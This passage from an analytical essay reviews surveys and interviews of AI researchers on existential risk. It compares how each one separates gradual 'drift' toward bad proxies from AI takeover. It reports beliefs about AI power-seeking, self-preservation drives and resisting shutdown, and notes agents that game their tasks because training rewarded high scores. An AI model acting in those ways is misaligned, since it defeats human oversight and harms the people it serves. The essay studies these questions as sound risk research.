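Wording can have much larger effects. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme example, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some improbable events. Experts may be less susceptible, and the AI researchers who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. But several of the gaps in the table are larger than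 an estimate of one or two percentage points for drift.

Drift can count under the three questions about disempowerment, but only if the disempowerment is comparable to extinction. Losing *some* influence, the condition in the 2020 survey's drift scenario, would not be enough. Slow extinction would count, as would a world in which people have no say in anything. Respondents could disagree about whether Clarke's comfortable world with only 1% of the reachable resources counts. Under the general question, a respondent could have put that world under "on balance good", since people would be better off than they are now. The general question may therefore miss the most drift, although its wording is the broadest of the four.

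Grace and colleagues thought that the similar answers to the four questions might mean that most of the "extremely bad" probability was for extinction or severe disempowerment. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show how respondents divided their estimates between the two. The results don't distinguish someone who gives 10% to extinction and nothing to disempowerment without extinction from someone who does the reverse.

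The survey came closer to separating drift from power-seeking in a question about the likely traits of advanced AI systems in 2043, which about 650 respondents answered. Of these, 82% considered it likely or very likely that at least some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only one of eleven traits with a median answer below an even chance. Respondents also read a version of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

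So AI researchers in general seem to find the raw material of drift easier to believe in than the raw material of takeover. That doesn't mean they consider a drift catastrophe more likely. Systems that find unexpected ways to raise a score are already common and mostly do limited harm, while one sufficiently capable system that seeks power might be enough for a takeover. (A further question, about how much concern eleven worrying scenarios deserved, did not ask for probabilities.)

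People who reject the subject may also have chosen not to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined and argued that the questions' framing promotes the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the medians are too high.

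AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the results were skewed much by worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%, so researchers already worried about AI did not produce that figure. But people who have thought so little about the subject have probably not compared a slow loss of influence with extinction. The 5% is therefore better evidence that AI researchers take the possibility of some catastrophe seriously than that they have any view about drift.

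### An expert panel that counts deaths

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In this wave, a global catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

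The experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe separately for two scenarios set in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical work.

| AI-related catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

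Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one occurred.

None of these figures puts an upper limit on the probability of drift, because an expert who was certain of drift could consistently answer 0%. Roughly 4% of people die in any ordinary five-year period, so deaths would have to more than double to meet the panel's definition of catastrophe, and nothing in the central versions of Part 1 causes that. People could lose all their influence and still live comfortably into old age, which would not meet the definition. Even extinction would probably not meet it if people died out over two centuries because they had fewer and fewer children.

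A death toll appeals to people who run forecasting panels because they can check it. It would be hard to check whether a society had *permanently* lost control of its proxies, and official figures would be least trustworthy if it had. The outcomes best suited to forecasting therefore leave out drift.

The panel also estimated risks that don't require mass death. The median expert gave a 15% probability to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated what share of each respondent's total risk came from AI, a calculation that the published results of the 2020 survey don't allow. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total to AI if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.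 The 2020 team had the same difficulty with catastrophes "due to AI".

Respondents gave smaller disasters much higher probabilities. The median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A badly chosen proxy could cause such an error, but the damage would be conspicuous and people could learn from it. An early accident might make permanent drift less likely if it persuaded governments to correct the proxies they use while they still could.

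The panel's closest question to drift was about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classified as authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. In that scenario, people lose influence mostly to other people, and not necessarily permanently. Drift could also leave elections and courts formally in place while important decisions were made elsewhere, and a country where this happened might keep a respectable score on the index.

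### How one set of beliefs gives different answers

An imaginary researcher gives AI a 20% chance of ruining the future, divided among five outcomes. Leaving aside the expert panel's conditions about the speed of progress, a literal reading of the questions would include or exclude those outcomes as follows.

| What happens | Invented probability | Bensinger's question about intentions | 2026 summit | AI Impacts' question about AI advances | Expert panel |
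|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover quickly kills most people before 2100 | 6% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A takeover leaves most people alive but powerless before 2100 | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drift leaves people powerless and miserable before 2100 | 2% | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drift leaves people comfortable but with 1% of the resources within reach, before 2100 | 5% | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |
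| The same comfortable drift becomes permanent only after 2100 | 3% | Probably | No | Unclear | No |
| **Answer** | **20%** | **10–20%** | **12–17%** | **12–20%** | **6%** |

The researcher gives drift a 10% probability. The answer to the expert panel's question is only 6%, so anyone who treated it as an upper limit would underestimate drift. On the strictest reading, the answers to the summit and AI Impacts questions are both 12%. That is higher than 10%, but only 2 of the 12 points are for drift and the rest are for takeover. If the researcher lowered the takeover portion from 10 points to 3, both answers would fall to 5%, half the probability of drift, which would still be 10%.

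When a question includes all drift, each respondent's probability for drift can't exceed their own total. The group's median and mean for drift therefore can't exceed the median and mean of the totals, because lowering numbers in a list can't raise its median or mean.

The 2020 survey therefore gives a firmer limit than any of the later ones, because its instructions explicitly included catastrophes that humanity survives. The median total was about 10%, so the median probability of a drift catastrophe among those respondents can't have been above about 10%, regardless of which drift shares went with which totals in the unpublished answers. This limit doesn't cover respondents who took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. Bensinger's question about intentions gives a similar limit of 30% for his respondents, if they counted harm from systems that did what their owners wanted.

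Neither total sets a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe from drift. The MIRI staff who answered Bensinger's survey had a median of 70%, which could include a very high probability of catastrophe from drift, but someone who expects a hostile superintelligence to kill everyone would attribute nearly all of it to takeover.

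## Surveys and interviews that ask which dangers researchers find most serious

Some studies ask researchers to rate a list of dangers, respond to claims about AI, or name their greatest worry. The answers give some indication of what kind of catastrophe researchers have in mind, which an overall probability does not. They show how readily researchers think of anything like drift, and sometimes whether it worries them more than a takeover does, but seldom how probable they consider either one.

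### Eleven scenarios

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew the most ratings of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI helps spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
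| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71% |

Six of the eleven scenarios received one of these two ratings from more than half of the respondents, and all eleven received one from more than 30%.

None of the top five scenarios involves AI systems taking control, so any takeover scenario among the other six worried at most 71% of respondents. None of the five describes people permanently losing influence to bad proxies either, but manipulation and authoritarian control resemble episodes in Part 1 of Christiano's essay. If that loose resemblance is enough to count manipulation (79%) as a symptom of drift, then a symptom of drift worried more researchers than takeover did. But a politician or a foreign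 government can also use AI for manipulation, and nothing in the scenario makes the damage permanent.

A rating of concern also differs from a credence. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, respondents might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their answers can't be used to tell which. Suppose a researcher gives false information a 90% chance of doing harm that rates 5 on a scale of 100, and gives permanent drift a 4% chance of doing harm that rates 100. Multiplying chance by harm gives 4.5 for false information and 4 for drift. The researcher could reasonably be about equally concerned about both, although one probability is more than twenty times the other.

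The rating scale also hides differences in probability estimates. "Extreme" is the highest rating, so someone who gives drift a 5% chance and someone who gives it 50% may both choose it. Respondents could also give every scenario the same rating, whereas the 2020 scenario survey required respondents to divide the risk among scenarios. The five percentages in the table add up to 382%, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. Because the question covered only thirty years, a respondent who expected drift to become permanent in 2080 had good reason to rate it low.

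Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought the ratings were odd given the same researchers' probabilities. He argued that anyone who saw a 10% chance of human extinction from AI should be extremely concerned about it. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two sets of answers may be consistent, since most of the extinction questions did not have the ratings' thirty-year limit. But if Mowshowitz is right that people rate their concern lower than their own probabilities warrant, the ratings are a poor guide even to how researchers would rank the dangers by expected harm.

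Another question in the survey asked about the importance of Stuart Russell's argument about getting what you ask for. The full wording, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces, combines two dangers. One is that a system's objective may leave out things people care about, which is the trouble with a bad proxy. The other is that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources to succeed at its task, which is power-seeking. A respondent could have found the argument important because of either danger, so the answers don't measure concern about drift alone.

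In follow-up questions, 57% of respondents said this problem was harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% said it was more valuable to work on today.

### A panel that gave both concerns and probabilities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, conducted between September and November 2025. The same experts gave both ratings of concern and probabilities. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous ratings and reasons.

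For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power in a few hands, and about 17% for misaligned AI.

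These figures are much higher than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, mostly because the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. A million deaths would be terrible, but humanity would survive with its prospects intact. Saeri and colleagues' scale is useful for studying drift because it also counts losses without deaths. One of its examples of catastrophic harm is a global collapse of democracy or a locked-in authoritarian order. A permanent loss of influence to badly chosen proxies could qualify on the same grounds, though this is very unlikely to happen by September 2030, when the five-year period ends.

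The closest comparison here between slow and sudden dangers is between concentrated power, at 18%, and misaligned AI, at 17%. The two are level, since the uncertainty around the 18% runs from 12% to 25%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards, misaligned AI fell to 9% and concentrated power only to 11%. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits, so the concentration of power reinforces itself. Saeri and colleagues connect this to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep power partly because economies and states need them.

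But the panel defined concentrated power as power held by particular companies or groups. In the drift scenario, even the systems' owners lose control of the future. An expert who feared a few dominant companies might think those companies could get what they wanted from AI.

The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most over the same five years, this time from the full list. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts) and concentrated power (24%). The order did not always match the estimates of harm. For example, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Clarke gave dependence on AI as one reason for expecting people to leave bad proxies in place, so treating the concern ranking as a severity ranking would overstate the severity of one contributor to proxy drift.

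Part of that gap arises because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but everyone could vote on every risk when choosing their top three. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find dangers outside their fields more vivid, or that the severity scale left out something the experts cared about. They also warn that the scale's thresholds are easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social and economic change. If so, the panel's probabilities would be too low for dangers that resemble drift, even if the experts had thought about them carefully.

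### Tools, agents and the off switch

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such judgements. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and four of these concern how a catastrophe might happen.

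| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

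Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. People with the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

Drift fits neither outlook well. The AI systems may remain tools, in the sense that they pursue only the measures people gave them, yet people still can't control the result. Someone who agreed that AIs will be tools could still believe drift is a danger, but would look like a sceptic in this survey.

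The statement about the off switch comes closest to separating drift from takeover, because both scenarios require it to be false. In a takeover, the systems resist being switched off, while in drift, people may be unable to switch off the systems that run their hospitals and police, or unwilling to because the official figures look good. Safety researchers rejected the statement almost unanimously. They differed from the academics by 1.6 points on it, compared with less than 0.4 on whether AIs will develop drives for self-preservation.

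Some safety researchers may have doubted the off switch because of obstacles other than AI resistance, such as dependence or competition. If they had doubted it only because they expected AI systems to resist, the gap on self-preservation would probably be wider. The evidence for this is thin, because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The word "always" also makes the off-switch statement easy to reject, since one system that people couldn't turn off would make it false.

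In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from protecting themselves and gaining resources. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of this idea. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The two figures can't both be right, but on either one, most of the experts knew little or nothing about a central argument for expecting a takeover.

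Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining the concepts when they communicate with others. This assumes that knowing the concepts causes worry, but people who are already worried may be the ones who read the literature. Ignorance of the theory is also a better explanation for doubts about takeover than for doubts about drift, because nobody needs to know about instrumental convergence to understand how a police force can improve its figures without making anyone safer.

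In the same survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. They presumably thought catastrophe was less likely than other people claim but still likely enough to deserve attention.

### Worries in researchers' own words

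*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) included an open-ended question, unlike the studies above, which all named the dangers for respondents: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, based at University College London, emailed about 99,500 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted the 3,718 answers to this question into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three.

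No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, then misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. No category corresponds to drift, but parts of it turn up in several places:

| Category | Share of answers | A typical answer, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People use AI for ever weightier decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests |
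| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI takes over and humans go extinct |
| Human in the loop | 1.9% | People hand important decisions to algorithms and take little part in them |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually lose their power as AI systems become more capable and general |

Someone describing the early stages of Part 1 could have given the typical answers under human oversight, disempowerment, and alignment and control, but so could someone who expects a takeover and chose milder words. The disempowerment category, at 1% or about 37 people, includes losing a sense of meaning to automation as well as losing power.

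O'Donovan and colleagues use the figure for existential risk to argue that AI safety pays too much attention to speculative, long-term dangers. They conclude that most researchers treat AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it. This is persuasive as a description of what comes to mind first, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

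The open question is a much weaker guide to probability, because each person was supposed to name one worry. If a hundred researchers all gave a 90% chance to serious job losses and a 5% chance to human extinction, they might all write "jobs". Then 0% would name extinction in the open question, while a survey that asked for probabilities would report a median of 5%. Both results would be accurate, and the actual figures from the two surveys, 3.4% and a median of 5%, are compatible in the same way.

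The result also depends on how the team divided the answers into categories. It counted existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and disempowerment separately. Together they total 12%, which would put a combined category ahead of malicious use, although the true total is lower if some answers belong to more than one of them. Merging malicious use with misuse as well would put that pair back on top. Clarke had hoped that open questions would avoid the influence of a fixed list. They do for respondents, but the researcher who sorts the answers still has to choose the categories.

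Concern about drift is harder to classify from people's answers than concern about takeover. "Rogue AI" is a well-known phrase, and an answer that uses it is easy to classify. Someone who fears that society will come to run on false measures might write about profit-driven companies, overuse, manipulation or poor regulation, each of which has its own category.

### The dispute over supplying the scenario

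O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts' survey treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the future by asking them for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. In their view, this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves respondents no way to frame the risk differently. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed.

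Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part in the 2023 survey because its questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He thought such vague ideas distracted from urgent present-day problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

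AI Impacts had defended its method in an FAQ that O'Donovan and colleagues recommend. Its main argument is that the result does not depend on any single wording, since every version of the extinction question produced a similar median. AI Impacts reasons that if the median researcher sees a 5% chance within a hundred years, the chance over all time must be at least as high.

AI Impacts also checked whether senior researchers were less likely to take part. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but their opinions were similar to those of other respondents. Of these authors, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48% among people who had spent twenty years or more in their current field.

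This is good evidence that the numbers are not just a product of how the question was phrased or who replied. It does not show that researchers would have raised the subject themselves, since every version of the question mentioned it. The University College London team also used ready-made lists elsewhere in its questionnaire. When respondents picked possible harms from a list borrowed from a survey of the British public, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

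A question about extinction that names no mechanism can't distinguish drift from takeover, and an open question about the greatest worry will miss anyone who ranks drift second. Getting estimates for drift would require asking researchers to read a description of the mechanism and then say how likely it is. Van Erven's complaint suggests this remedy, though he may not have intended it.

Experts may express much more concern about losing control to AI when asked about it directly. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center asked experts how much control people will keep over important decisions as digital systems and AI spread. Their answers were split. They agreed that companies and governments would extend AI's role in daily life in useful ways, but many worried that people would become less able to control their own choices. This mix of benefits and shrinking control resembles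 the first half of Part 1. Pew's experts were a varied group and not a random sample, so the split doesn't measure opinion among safety researchers. It does suggest that the 1% who mentioned disempowerment unprompted in 2024 are a small fraction of those who would take it seriously if asked.

### Seventeen interviews

Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project for the research organisation FAR AI. McLean asked them whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe and, if so, what the most likely way was. Most used Toby Ord's definition of the term, which includes catastrophes that people survive.

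Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common answer. Seven respondents accepted that scenario to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. The remaining eight didn't necessarily reject it, because McLean counted only the views that came up and not every interview covered the same topics. Four respondents leaned strongly towards uncertainty and expected a chain of events too complicated for any simple story to capture.

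Nobody in McLean's account named proxies that slowly stop matching what people want as the likeliest route. Several described neighbouring dangers:

- Daniel Filan imagined an economy that AI systems run with very little human input, in a way that is roughly compatible with people but not quite. At some point it stops making sense for humans to be in charge, and they end up in something like a wildlife reserve the size of Australia.
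- Nora Belrose worried most about extreme inequality that becomes locked in, and gave it about a 5% chance, against about 1% for an AI takeover.
- Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems which don't reliably follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover.
- Alex Turner expected a mixture of shifts in wealth, lost jobs and a gradual loss of human control and autonomy.

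Filan's story is the closest to drift, since it begins with AI systems that are slightly wrong and no one seizes power. But it ends with people living in a reserve and not allowed to interfere with the world outside. Something must be stopping them, so by then the AI systems are holding on to power, whether or not they set out to gain it. Belrose is unusual in giving separate figures for two kinds of catastrophe, and rates the slower one five times as likely, at 5%. Human elites win in the slower one, so the 5% can't be used as an estimate for drift.

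David Krueger blamed humanity's inability to coordinate. He added that people have no agreed way to combine their preferences, and that many things can corrupt the process of finding out what those preferences are. This is the mechanism of proxy drift, in which the measure of what people want goes wrong, but Krueger's scenario ends differently. He said the eventual result would be an out-of-control replicator that looks much like the conventional idea of a superintelligence. If a survey let him choose only one scenario, it would probably record his answer as a takeover, as the 2020 survey's exclusion rule would have required.

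Seventeen people are too few for meaningful percentages, and McLean chose them partly for their diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, and its researchers would almost certainly have added to the count for takeover. McLean asks readers to take the results "appropriately lightly" and refers those who want more rigor to an earlier survey with 135 people. This is probably the 2020 scenario survey, which invited 135 people but received fewer replies.

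The interviews are also dated. GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, and Turner based his case against takeover on how such models behaved. When asked for a short program in a few words, they usually write the one the user had in mind. Since then, agents have pursued their tasks by means their users never wanted, as in Christiano's 2026 example. Evidently, a system can understand a request and still violate its spirit when its training rewarded high scores. The last interview also took place almost a year before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so Filan and Turner were describing a slow loss of control before the field had a widely used name for it.
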